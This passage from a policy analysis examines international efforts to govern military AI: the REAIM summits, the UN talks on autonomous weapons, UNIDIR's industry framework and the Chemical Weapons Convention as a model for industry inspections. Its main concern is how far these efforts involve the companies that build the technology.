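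The 2026 text, Pathways to Action, concentrates on procedures. REAIM recommends that armed forces train operators before they use an AI system, limit each system to the uses they have tested it for, and consider arrangements for communicating in a crisis. It also recommends that each government have a responsible official, such as a "Chief Responsible AI Officer". The text doesn't repeat the Blueprint's nuclear clause, but it builds on the Blueprint and so doesn't withdraw the clause.

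Support fell as the texts became more specific.

| Summit | Text | Attendance | Endorsing states at the close | Later count | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | Call to Action | People from over 80 countries | More than 60 | 58 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul, 2024 | Blueprint for Action | Over 90 states | 61 | 63 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| A Coruña, 2026 | Pathways to Action | 85 states | 35 | 45 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

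Counts of endorsements at The Hague differ slightly. The Dutch foreign minister claimed more than 60 on the day (Hoekstra (2023), in *Speech by Minister Hoekstra at the REAIM summit closing event*), while Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* counted 57 a month later. The Dutch-backed commission later gave a figure of 58.

The figure of 35 out of 85 for A Coruña comes from the day the summit closed. Five more states had endorsed the text by late February, and the total had reached 45 by July. That is still 18 fewer than Seoul's total, but the drop is smaller than the first reports suggested.

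Which states did not endorse the text matters more than how many. They include the United States and China, where most of the companies that build advanced AI are based. Russia, India and Israel are also missing from the Spanish list, and the only nuclear-armed states on it are Britain, France and Pakistan.

### Why the United States and China stayed out

Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), a Reuters story and the main news report on the outcome, doesn't quote either government on its reasons for opting out. Attendees and delegates said that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. Afina thought that some states were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even in a non-binding text.

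The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" like the one among the Pentagon's AI suppliers, because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to be more restricted than their adversaries. He mentioned how fast Russia and China were moving.

*The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies, also describes some of that winter's international disputes. Relations between Washington and Beijing had deteriorated, and Europeans feared that the United States might annex Greenland. Europe and the United States also disagreed over Ukraine and the regulation of large technology companies.

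Politics probably explains the American absence better than the text's content does. The United States had endorsed the Blueprint, including its nuclear clause, and the new text is hedged with phrases such as "where appropriate" and "on a voluntary basis". The bigger change between the two summits was the arrival of the Trump administration. Afina's explanation may fit China better, because China withdrew its support in Seoul, when the text first became more specific. China had also recommended in 2023 that states work through the United Nations instead. These are inferences from timing, and either government may have had other reasons.

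### What the 2026 text asks of companies

Pathways to Action describes REAIM in its second paragraph as a "State-led, multistakeholder initiative". The states attribute the forum's "distinct added value" to its multi-stakeholder character, including the industry expertise it can draw on. Paragraph 7 addresses the recommendations that follow to all stakeholders, including industry, "as applicable". Paragraphs 25 to 28, near the end, deal specifically with industry, universities and civil society.

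The endorsers encourage joint initiatives and basic research to make AI more secure and reliable, including research on why a model produces a given output, known as interpretability (paragraph 25). They commit to engaging with their "respective national industrial ecosystems" and raising awareness of the three summit texts (paragraph 26). They also invite companies to deal "proactively" with design problems in user interfaces and human-machine interaction (paragraph 27), and call on future hosts to strengthen links with industry so that the two sides can jointly turn the principles into practical guidance (paragraph 28).

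Only paragraph 27 asks companies to do anything about the design of their products. It is right to address design, because such choices are the "back door" that Bode and Huelss describe. But the paragraph sets no standard for a good interface, so a company could do very little and still claim to have followed it.

Paragraph 26 would have more effect if the United States and China had endorsed it. Norway and Chile can raise awareness among their own companies, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and Alibaba are not headquartered in any endorsing state. Google DeepMind is a partial exception because it is based in London, although its parent company signs the Pentagon contracts.

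The four paragraphs create no duties for companies, so a developer doesn't have to share its test results or disclose a failure. Nobody monitors whether companies follow the recommendations, and a supplier that ignores them faces no penalty. The paragraphs also don't address whether a supplier may limit military use of its product, the question that divided Anthropic and the Pentagon.

Paragraph 18 contains the most promising recommendation for learning what companies know. It covers audit trails and documentation throughout a system's life, with "mechanisms for incident reporting and lessons learned". Companies could reasonably read this as advice to them as well as to armed forces. However, the paragraph doesn't define an incident, specify who should receive the reports or protect the people who make them.

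Paragraphs 25 to 28, which cover industry, are weaker on information sharing than the 2023 Call to Action. In the Call to Action, states encouraged companies to share good practices and policies with others, subject to national security and trade secrets. The later paragraphs do not repeat this request.

Paragraph 10 has another gap, since it assigns legal and ethical responsibility to "States and individuals (rather than machines and algorithms)" and so leaves out the company that built the system. The wording is sensible in one respect, as it is evidently meant to stop commanders from blaming the software. But an engineer might be responsible as an individual, while the firm that set the deadline and cut the testing goes unmentioned.

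### The Global Commission's report

At the first summit, the Dutch government launched the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (GC REAIM) to develop ideas that states might later adopt. The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), a think tank, served as its secretariat, and Britain helped fund its work. The commission closed in September 2025 after publishing its main report, according to HCSS.

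Byung-se Yun, a former South Korean foreign minister, chaired the commission, which had 17 other members and an advisory group of 31 experts. The commissioners included the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the Chinese AI researcher Yi Zeng and Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who had worked on AI policy at the Pentagon. Bode and Afina were in the advisory group.

GC REAIM's *Responsible by Design* (2025) lists the members without their affiliations, so it doesn't show whether any of them had ties to AI companies. In their foreword, the Dutch ministers describe the contributors as ranging from philosophers and ethicists to computer scientists, military personnel and lawyers, but don't mention anyone from industry. The organisations thanked for commenting on drafts include several ministries, the Red Cross and the NATO Innovation Fund, which invests in start-ups, but no AI developer.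 This kept the commission at some distance from the companies it was advising, but it also meant that the people with the most direct knowledge of frontier models had no visible part in the review.

The commission's main idea is responsibility by design, which means building legal and ethical requirements into a system from the start and keeping to them until the system is retired. It says the many people who build, buy and use military AI share responsibility for it. The commission notes that international law imposes no direct liability on companies, but it says developers should still make sure their technology does not contribute to violations of human rights or the laws of war.

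Its five core recommendations are to:

1. base military AI on ethical principles and international law;
2. agree, at a legally binding level, to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control;
3. adopt national policies that guarantee human responsibility, with rigorous testing;
4. set up a permanent dialogue between states, industry and civil society;
5. create an expert network to help states that lack knowledge of the field.

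The third recommendation is that governments monitor their companies' compliance and create "positive incentives" for responsible design. This is practical because a defence ministry can write design requirements into a contract, while no international body can currently punish a software firm for a careless interface. But it also makes the strictness of the rules depend on the government buying the software. A government that wants fewer restrictions, as the Pentagon did in its dispute with Anthropic, can create incentives in the opposite direction.

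The fourth recommendation would do the most for shared ownership. Under it, the yearly summits could develop into a permanent body with a secretariat and a regular place for industry, possibly within the United Nations. According to RSIS, the states at A Coruña took up only the first and third recommendations. RSIS thinks they avoided the permanent dialogue and the expert network because new institutions cost money, and avoided the nuclear agreement because nuclear-armed states don't want conditions on their arsenals.

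In its *Submission of the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence* to the UN Secretary-General, GC REAIM had warned of a further obstacle, a "trust deficit" between states, international organisations and the private sector. The submission also mentions more ambitious ideas that members had discussed, such as an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems and a consortium to set guidelines for testing AI.

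### The US Political Declaration

The United States launched its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at the first summit. It sets out good practice for states to endorse and, like the summit texts, isn't legally binding. Companies have no role in it comparable to their role at the summits.

The Declaration had one advantage over REAIM, a structure for continuing work between meetings. The Biden administration convened the endorsing states for a plenary in 2024, where they formed working groups on assurance, accountability and oversight. All efforts to advance the Declaration paused after the Trump administration took office, according to Harjani (2026) in *Framing Expectations for the Fourth REAIM Summit*.

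The Declaration had the support of the United States, which has the most important AI companies, but it depended on the US government, and the work stopped when the government changed. REAIM has survived the loss of both the United States and China because middle powers take turns hosting it, but they have much less influence over the companies.

### Whether the summits are worth holding

The best argument for the summits is that other bodies have taken up their ideas. UNIDIR's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* credits REAIM and the Political Declaration with prompting the attention that led to a UN General Assembly resolution on military AI in 2024. The Netherlands and South Korea led both the summits and the resolution, which makes the resolution weaker evidence of the summits' influence on others. But it did pass with overwhelming support.

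A common vocabulary is a more modest benefit. The 2026 text includes the commission's phrase "responsibility by design" and its ideas about responsibility throughout a system's life. Officials who mean the same thing by "testing" or "human judgement" can at least find out where they disagree, and companies that sell to several countries would benefit from similar requirements.

The Seoul summit's influence on nuclear policy is harder to establish. Two months later, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should decide on the use of nuclear weapons, as RSIS's *The REAIM "Blueprint for Action" Needs Skin in the Game* (2025) recounts. But China had just declined to endorse the Blueprint, and the United States had made a similar commitment in 2022. The summit probably reflected a consensus that was already forming.

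REAIM also brings in countries that rarely have a voice on military technology. The organisers held regional consultations before the second and third summits, and Kenya's meetings attracted 17 African countries, according to the Kenyan Ministry of Defence's *Kenya to host global military AI summit in 2027* (2026). But the consultations haven't produced many endorsements. The only African states on the Spanish list are Ghana, Kenya, Morocco and Senegal.

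The case against the summits is that three of them have produced no obligations, while their group of supporters has shrunk. In its 2025 commentary, RSIS complained that the Blueprint came without guidance or funding for implementation. The 2026 text provides some guidance but still doesn't commit anyone to funding implementation.

A voluntary text also does little about the dilemma that Brekelmans described. A government that would gain an advantage by accepting fewer limits than its rivals can still do so after endorsing Pathways to Action, because nobody checks compliance or penalizes violations. The summits might help if the main problem is that governments are uncertain about one another's intentions, since regular contact can correct exaggerated fears. That benefit is smallest when the most feared rivals don't take part.

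On balance, the summits are a useful place to prepare rules, and they cost little compared with military AI. They fall short of joint governance because companies can attend, speak and exhibit, but states decide on the text, and neither group is held accountable for breaches.

### Plans for Nairobi

Kenya will host the fourth summit in April 2027. It first announced 7 and 8 April, but Capital FM's *Kenya to host global military AI summit in Nairobi in 2027* (2026) reported in October that the summit would take place on 14 and 15 April and that technology companies would take part. Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy on technology, wants the summit to focus on implementation. The topics should include standards for how governments deal with private technology suppliers, according to The Standard's *Kenya to host global military AI Summit, a first for Africa*.

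Harjani, a researcher at RSIS, argues that Kenya should stop treating another outcome document as the main goal. He suggests giving more help to regions that lack expertise and, borrowing an idea from the Political Declaration, setting up working groups to write guidelines on specific issues. He also proposes a permanent platform for engaging the private sector, which he says is often absent from multilateral talks. The platform could discuss AI safety and standards of responsible conduct for companies.

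The standards for dealing with suppliers could matter more than the platform. The 45 endorsers include Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, all of which buy a lot of military technology. If they agreed to ask every supplier for the same test results and incident reports, even American companies would have to comply to sell to them. The agreement would not need the United States or China to sign, but it also wouldn't restrain either country's armed forces. A supplier with a large enough Pentagon contract might also give up the smaller customers rather than comply.

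In October 2026 the United States told the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee that the United Nations was not the right place to discuss military "superintelligence". Supporters of international regulation said they would raise the issue in Nairobi, PressAfrik reports. The United States has not endorsed a REAIM text since 2024, so these supporters may be moving the discussion to another forum where it will not commit itself.

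## The United Nations talks on military AI and autonomous weapons

Governments are also discussing military AI in two sets of talks at the United Nations. One deals with autonomous weapons, under a 1980 treaty on conventional arms. The other takes place in the General Assembly and covers the rest of military AI, such as software that recommends targets to a commander. States make the decisions in both, and companies have little visible part. Companies take part mainly through a UN research institute that one company helps to fund.

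### A treaty that any member can block

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or that strike soldiers and civilians alike. Its protocols contain the specific rules for mines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and other weapons, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Members have been discussing autonomous weapons since 2014, and many want a new protocol.

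CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* explains that the convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so a single objection can stop a proposal. If each state would accept any rule up to a certain strictness, the strictest rule that could pass is the strictest one the least willing state would accept. Under majority voting, it would be the strictest one the median state would accept. Real diplomacy is a little more flexible, because a state that objects alone annoys its partners, and they can offer it something in return for dropping its objection. But India, Israel, Russia and the United States have repeatedly used the consensus requirement to block talks on a binding agreement, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025).

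Those four countries and China all belong to the convention, but none of the five endorsed the 2026 REAIM text. A protocol they accepted would therefore cover the main military rivals, and a government can accept stricter limits if its adversaries have the same ones. Consensus helps keep such states in the talks because they know that nobody can outvote them.

A protocol binds only the states that join it, so an opponent could let other states adopt one and then ignore it. Opponents block adoption anyway, presumably because critics could use the protocol as a standard for judging every army, including those of states that had not joined.

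### The expert group's text

In 2023 the members told a group of governmental experts to agree on the "elements of an instrument" without deciding whether that instrument would be legally binding. Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch chaired the group, which met formally for 30 days over three years and worked from a "rolling text" that he kept revising. The group adopted its final report by consensus on the night of 4 September 2026.

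In den Bosch later summarised the report for diplomats preparing the review conference, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The report defines lethal autonomous weapons, affirms that the laws of war apply to them, and requires human judgement and control. It also lists ways to reduce risk over a weapon's lifetime and covers responsibility when something goes wrong.

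States worked on the definition until the last evening. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December of that year, describes a weapon combined with technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator stepping in. Before the group adopted the final version, in den Bosch stated for the record that the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designer intended. States had considered definitions based on a weapon's purpose or main function but had not adopted them.

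The convention's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers uses a design test instead, covering only lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently. The capability test suits software better, because under a design test a manufacturer could sell a drone as a reconnaissance aircraft and add the ability to choose its own targets in a later update. The new definition seems to leave out a weapon that forces send against a specific group of targets they have picked, such as a particular enemy formation. It applies if they give the weapon only a category, such as "tanks", and the weapon finds the individual targets itself.

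The December draft prohibits the use of autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the laws of war require. Under the draft, states should also restrict which types of target a weapon can attack alone, where, for how long and how many times. They should make sure a weapon can't significantly change its mission parameters, including by learning during the operation, without a person's involvement.

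The adopted report is weaker than the earlier drafts. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Russia, the United States and some other states insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reported that Russia and the United States prefer national guidelines to binding international rules, and that Washington particularly wanted flexibility on human judgement. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute.

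Russia welcomed the report but saw no convincing reason for new restrictions. Its delegate argued that autonomous weapons could make it easier to comply with the laws of war, and that each state should choose its own form of human control. The first argument is worth considering, since a weapon that identifies targets more accurately than a frightened soldier could spare civilians. But letting each state choose its own form of control undermines that argument, because outsiders can't tell whether a weapon is that accurate if each state sets its own standard and checks its own weapons.

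### What the text requires of developers

The text places no duties directly on companies. The December draft doesn't mention them and assigns responsibility to "States, parties to armed conflict, and individuals", much as REAIM's 2026 text does. Several of the draft's clauses would still have affected developers indirectly.

The clearest provision directs states not to manufacture, acquire, stockpile or transfer autonomous weapons that can't be used lawfully. Another requires that the draft's prohibitions and other measures "be taken into account" in design and development. States should also test the weapons in realistic simulations, try to prevent bias in data sets, and provide interfaces that operators can understand. An army that buys its software needs its supplier's help to take these steps, so a ministry that followed the draft would have to write much of it into its contracts.

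Under the draft, states are also to prevent and suppress violations "by persons or on territory under their jurisdiction". A government could use that clause as the basis for a criminal law that applies to company directors. But the clause covers only violations of international law, which mostly governs how forces use weapons, so an engineer would probably not commit one by writing careless code.

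The final report no longer includes references to design and development, according to Human Rights Watch. It also omits the earlier references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. A commander can decide where and when to use a weapon, but only its developers can make it predictable or keep a record of why it selected a target. The deletions therefore removed most of the text that was relevant to software companies.

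There is no agreed test for whether a neural network is "explainable", and a state may reasonably hesitate to promise a quality it can't measure. Engineers routinely measure reliability, however. The Pentagon's directive 3000.09 requires rigorous testing, so the United States was resisting an international version of something it already asks of its own programmes.

The report still includes legal reviews, in which states assess whether international law would prohibit a weapon's use before they field it. To review an AI system, they need to know how often it fails and under what conditions, but much of that information belongs to the developer. The December draft encouraged states to share their review practices with one another voluntarily, allowing for "commercial restrictions on proprietary information".

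Türkiye, which has a large drone industry, wanted companies' secrets protected more explicitly. According to an automatic United Nations transcript of the session on 4 September, its delegate said that the report doesn't require anyone to share proprietary technology, source code or training data, and that it should not affect legitimate research and industrial activity. No other delegation responded before the chair suspended the meeting, and the statement doesn't bind them. It does show how a company's interests can reach a closed negotiation through its home government.

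The official record shows no open attempt by companies to influence the group in 2026. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs lists five working papers for that year's sessions, one each from Egypt, Türkiye, the Red Cross, the Human Flag Association and the chair, whose paper is a summary. The chair, In den Bosch, thanked the Red Cross, civil society and academia for their expertise but didn't mention industry. The closest the official programme came to involving the technology's funders was a side event with investors, held by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots in September.

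### A mandate to "elaborate"

The convention's members met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 for a review conference, which they hold every five years. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations. Seventy of the 128 members had already said they favoured this.

Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which cites the Swiss broadcaster RTS. Early on 21 November the conference settled on "elaborate" instead. The expert group now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, including whether it should become a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement", while the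 Red Cross regretted what it saw as a missed opportunity. Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

Stop Killer Robots rightly called the mandate "watered-down", but the loss may be smaller than it seems. Even a mandate to negotiate would not have guaranteed a treaty, because Russia or the United States could have let negotiations begin and then blocked the treaty at the end. The delay is more serious. Campaigners asked for a one-year mandate but got a two-year one, and armed forces will be buying and fielding autonomous weapons throughout that time. By 2028 more governments will have weapons they don't want to give up, and more companies will have contracts to protect.

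Supporters of a treaty have a large majority in the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. In December 2024 the Assembly adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against. The resolution led to the Assembly's first meeting on the subject, which officials from 96 countries attended in May 2025. In October 2026, 163 states in the First Committee, the Assembly's disarmament committee, supported a resolution that called for negotiations.

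Governments are willing to do less than that majority suggests. Assembly resolutions of this kind aren't binding, so states give up very little by voting for them. Human Rights Watch counted only 76 states, six of them outside the convention, in favour of opening negotiations on the basis of the expert group's text.

### The General Assembly's debate on military AI

Most military AI falls outside the expert group's definition of an autonomous weapon because a person still approves the attack. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) recounts how the Maven Smart System helped US forces identify targets in Iran during the air strikes of February to April 2026. If an officer approves each target, Maven isn't an autonomous weapon under that definition, however little time the officer has to check the target.

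The General Assembly took up this wider field in resolution 79/239 of December 2024. It asked states and other interested groups, including industry, for their views on what military AI means for international peace and security. Replies were due by 11 April 2025, according to Afina and Persi Paoli (2025), researchers at UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. The Secretary-General used them for a report, A/80/78, published that June. Such a report can show where opinions differ, but it can't commit states to anything.

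In December 2025 the Assembly adopted a second resolution, 80/58, by 167 votes to 5 with 5 abstentions. It set up "informal exchanges" in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026, the first gathering under UN auspices on military AI as a whole. The United States voted against the resolution and did not attend the exchanges.

According to Klare, many participants in Geneva worried that AI would speed up combat decisions and leave less time for informed human judgement, which could lead to escalation and civilian deaths. Many also insisted that people must make any decision to use nuclear weapons. The proposals ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to information exchanges and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill. Russia opposed any binding measure. Participants largely agreed that they should keep talking, and South Korea's ambassador suggested that states consider next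 steps for the Assembly's autumn session.

*AI in the Military Domain* (2026), a commentary from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), describes the June exchanges as a possible start for one permanent forum that would replace today's patchwork of forums, but predicts that the great powers' reluctance will make this difficult. A single forum would suit companies, which can't send their few experts on military policy to every summit and committee. It would be less useful to other states if the country with the most important AI companies continued its boycott.

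A majority in the Assembly can outvote opponents but can't oblige them to do anything, while the convention could produce binding rules but lets opponents veto them. Neither forum gives companies a vote. Companies could send written views for the Secretary-General's report, but the speakers Klare mentions in Geneva were experts from governments and universities, and he mentions no companies.

### UNIDIR as the channel to industry

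Companies have had more input at UNIDIR, which does research and advises governments but has no power to make rules. According to UNIDIR (2026), it runs the Roundtable for AI, Security and Ethics (RAISE), which it launched with Microsoft's support for discussions among governments, companies and researchers. The roundtable's first policy brief, *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Afina and Persi Paoli, 2024), was meant to help prepare the Seoul REAIM summit.

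Maigné reports in *AI's 'Oppenheimer Moment'* that speakers from three companies raised concerns at UNIDIR's conference on AI, security and ethics in the spring of 2025. Arnaud Valli of Comand AI, which makes software for military commanders, warned that developers could lose touch with battlefield conditions. David Sully, chief executive of the London firm Advai, said that AI systems fail "all the time" and that it isn't hard to make them go wrong. Michael Karimian, Microsoft's director of digital diplomacy, wanted clear safeguards and said that companies have "a responsibility to share" what they learn.

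Sully's remark offers the kind of knowledge that diplomats lack, although Advai makes its money by testing AI, so it benefits when customers worry about failures. Karimian's remark is harder to assess. He spoke a few weeks after the Associated Press reported on the Israeli military's use of Microsoft's services, and sharing safety lessons would not have revealed what was on the company's servers. None of the three remarks is a detailed proposal for what states should require.

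In February 2026, at the REAIM summit in A Coruña, UNIDIR launched work on something more specific, a Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour, with the UN human rights office. In October, UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, still described the framework as under development. It will consist of voluntary principles and practical guidelines for companies that design, build or maintain military AI. It should also help governments decide what to ask for when they buy such systems, according to UNIDIR's *Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain*.

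The named contributors are Microsoft, Hitachi America and the Japan Defense Technology Foundation. Others have asked UNIDIR not to list them. Contributing doesn't commit a company to anything or imply that it endorses the result. Before the February launch, UNIDIR held a closed-door roundtable where companies discussed how customers might misuse their products and where testing falls short. Under the Chatham House rule, participants may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it.

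In June 2026 UNIDIR also gave this work a more permanent home, the Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security in Geneva. Giacomo Persi Paoli, the head of UNIDIR's technology programme, says in its *A new home for AI governance* (2026) that the centre will work more with industry. It was due to start a forum for governments, companies, researchers and civil society on 22 October. WAM's *UN to launch forum on AI in international peace and security* (2026) reports that the forum will concentrate on the industry framework, a shared dictionary of terms such as "autonomy", and the misuse of AI by armed groups. UNIDIR planned to consult defence firms, software developers, subcontractors and investors that week.

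Geiss told reporters that all five major nuclear powers have contributed money to the centre, according to Boston 25 News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI*. That much agreement is surprising, because the United States had boycotted the Assembly's meeting on the subject four months earlier. One explanation is that the forum is consultative and can't make decisions, so a government that joins risks very little. UNIDIR manages the centre, and an advisory council offers expert input.

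### Expertise and the risk of capture

UNIDIR's arrangement with Microsoft invites suspicion of regulatory capture, in which a body that sets rules for an industry comes to serve that industry's interests. Microsoft helps fund the institute's Security and Technology Programme, contributes to the framework the programme is drafting, and sells to armed forces that the framework is supposed to influence.

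The programme's researchers also wrote a briefing note to help states prepare their views for the Secretary-General's report, and UNIDIR has advised each host of the REAIM summits. A company's idea of responsible conduct could therefore reach diplomats through an adviser they regard as neutral, even if nobody behaved corruptly. The drafters might focus on documentation and staff training, which a large company already does, and give little attention to outside audits or compensation for victims. Smaller competitors would then have to pay for paperwork that costs Microsoft almost nothing extra.

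Some facts count against the objection. UNIDIR discloses who funds the programme, and *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (Afina, 2026) lists seven European governments as well as Microsoft. The acknowledgement doesn't give the size of each contribution, so readers can't tell how much the programme depends on Microsoft's money. The human rights office is a partner in the framework and has little reason to be lenient with suppliers. Governments also have an interest in weak rules. The five nuclear powers that fund the new centre have at least as much to lose from strict limits on military AI as Microsoft does.

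Geiss argues that companies' design and development decisions determine whether a military system is reliable and can operate lawfully. If that is right, guidelines written without companies would be guesswork. But the United Nations is accepting the risk of capture by companies, and it is not clear that it is getting the expertise it needs most. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Palantir aren't among the named contributors, though they may be among the unnamed ones. Microsoft knows a great deal about hosting military customers' data on its cloud, but it is a less obvious source on why a frontier model makes errors when analysing satellite images.

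The secrecy is a bigger problem than the funding, because a reader can allow for a known funder's interests but not for those of an anonymous contributor. Confidentiality does make an engineer more likely to admit that a system failed, since the admission can't be traced to an employer. That is a reason to protect what companies say about accidents, but not to hide who proposed which sentence of the guidelines. UNIDIR could keep its roundtables closed and still publish the drafting comments with names attached.

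For now, capture could do only limited damage, because companies and governments are free to ignore the framework. The danger would grow if defence ministries copied the guidelines into their contracts, or if the expert group drew on them for a protocol. Both steps would otherwise be welcome, since they are the most likely ways for a voluntary text to gain any force.

### The demand for binding rules

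Before the November conference, the human rights groups Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots jointly called for a protocol with legally binding prohibitions and controls (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026). Stop Killer Robots wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that humans can't meaningfully control, and to restrict all others.

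These demands are addressed to states. A protocol would bind companies only once governments had passed laws to carry it out, which is why the deleted references to design and development matter so much to the campaigners. Those references would have given governments an international standard to write into their laws on weapons manufacturers. A government can still pass such a law without them, but its companies will complain that foreign competitors face no similar rules. Campaigners have pursued duties for companies more directly in separate talks at the UN Human Rights Council, where states have been negotiating a binding treaty on business and human rights since 2014. That treaty is still unfinished and would also work through national law.

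Unlike the voluntary UNIDIR framework, binding rules would address the suppliers' dilemma that Anthropic faced at the Pentagon. A national law that applied to every supplier would address it at least within that country.

Such rules could also make companies more secretive, because a firm that reports a fault may be giving prosecutors evidence against itself. Aviation authorities have handled a similar problem by protecting people who report honest mistakes while still punishing recklessness. A law on military AI could make the same distinction, and guidelines on what a careful developer does would help courts apply it. The framework and a binding treaty are therefore less opposed than the debate between their supporters suggests.

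If the convention fails to produce a treaty by 2028, the states that want one could negotiate it elsewhere. Governments frustrated with the convention's rules on mines did this in 1997, when they agreed on a separate ban, and another group did it in 2008 to ban cluster munitions. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty, so both lacked some of the most important militaries.

The bans still affected some companies in countries that had not joined. Textron, an American manufacturer, announced in 2016 that it would stop making cluster bombs, citing falling orders and the difficulty of getting foreign sales approved. Investors had also come under pressure to sell shares in producers. A ban on autonomous weapons might influence Microsoft or Google similarly, because they have civilian customers and employees who care about the company's reputation. It would probably have less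 effect on a drone start-up that sells only to armed forces, especially if its government had refused to sign.

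## How the chemical weapons treaty inspects private industry

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. It came into force in 1997, and its 193 members include the United States, China and Russia. The treaty binds companies only through the laws of its member states, and a protocol on autonomous weapons would bind software companies in the same way. Even with this limitation, international inspectors visit about 200 industrial sites a year under the CWC.

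Earlier arms control treaties mostly limited the weapons armies deployed and left manufacturers alone. *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, cites inspections of missile factories under a US–Soviet treaty as one of the few exceptions. Chemical weapons needed a different approach because civilian factories make and sell many of the ingredients.

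### Why chemical companies helped to write the rules

In the 1980s Iraq attacked Iranian troops and its own Kurdish citizens with poison gas made partly from Western supplies. A West German company, Imhausen-Chemie, helped Libya build a chemical weapons plant at Rabta. Vrije Universiteit Brussel and GRIP (1991), a Belgian university and a peace research group, saw the Rabta affair as proof that governments needed national and international controls on exports of plants and raw materials. Several Western governments had been coordinating such controls since 1985. Chemical companies with customers worldwide stood to lose sales if licensing became stricter.

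The industry also had a bad reputation. US manufacturers had made Agent Orange, the herbicide that American forces sprayed over Vietnam, and a leak from a Union Carbide plant in 1984 killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. In 1990 two American manufacturers refused to sell the US Army an ingredient for a new nerve-gas shell. Officials considered forcing them to sell under the Defense Production Act, which Hegseth later threatened to use against Anthropic. But that June the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop making chemical weapons, so the government never had to test whether it could force the sale.

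In September 1989, Australia held a conference in Canberra for governments and chemical companies because the treaty talks in Geneva had stalled over verification. Pearls and Irritations' *The Australia Group at 40* reports that 66 countries sent representatives. The Los Angeles Times' *Chemical Makers Back Effort on Arms* reported that companies making up 95% of the world's chemical producers pledged to support a ban on chemical weapons. Tom Reynolds, Australia's chief industry delegate, called the pledge the first statement the global industry had ever made "on anything". The major producers had previously disagreed about letting inspectors into their plants.

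After the conference, a small Australian team worked on the treaty text in Geneva. Its scientific adviser drafted the lists of chemicals and the rules for checking them. The Indian defence think tank IDSA (2012) judges that support from industry and civil society was critical to many countries' decisions to ratify.

Companies also hosted trial inspections. From the late 1980s, more than a dozen countries ran them, many at working chemical plants. The trials could show negotiators which records an inspector needed and plant managers which secrets an inspection might expose, details that neither side could have learned from a draft treaty.

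The United States nearly stayed out of the treaty. Opponents in the Senate warned in 1997 that inspections would burden businesses and expose their trade secrets. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, which represented the large producers, replied that staying out would be worse, because the treaty restricts members' trade in certain chemicals with non-members. It estimated that US companies could lose up to $600 million in exports a year. The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26, five days before it came into force. The drafters had made staying out expensive, so companies could support inspections without acting against their shareholders' interests.

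### Schedules and national authorities

The treaty sorts dangerous chemicals into three lists, called schedules, according to the risk they pose and how much industry uses them. A fourth category covers plants that make large amounts of other organic chemicals. According to UK government guidance (2016), these plants matter because of their "versatile production capabilities", which means their owners could switch them to making more dangerous chemicals.

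| Category | Civilian use | Yearly amount that requires a declaration | Yearly amount that allows routine inspection | Inspectable sites, end of 2024 | Inspections in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1, such as sarin | Almost none | Generally over 100 grams | Any declared facility | 28 | 11 |
| Schedule 2, such as thiodiglycol | Small-scale | Over 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne | Over 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes | 229 | 42 |
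| Schedule 3, such as phosgene | Large-scale | Over 30 tonnes | Over 200 tonnes | 374 | 10 |
| Other organic chemicals | Large-scale | Over 200 tonnes, or 30 for some types | Over 200 tonnes | 4,441 | 137 |

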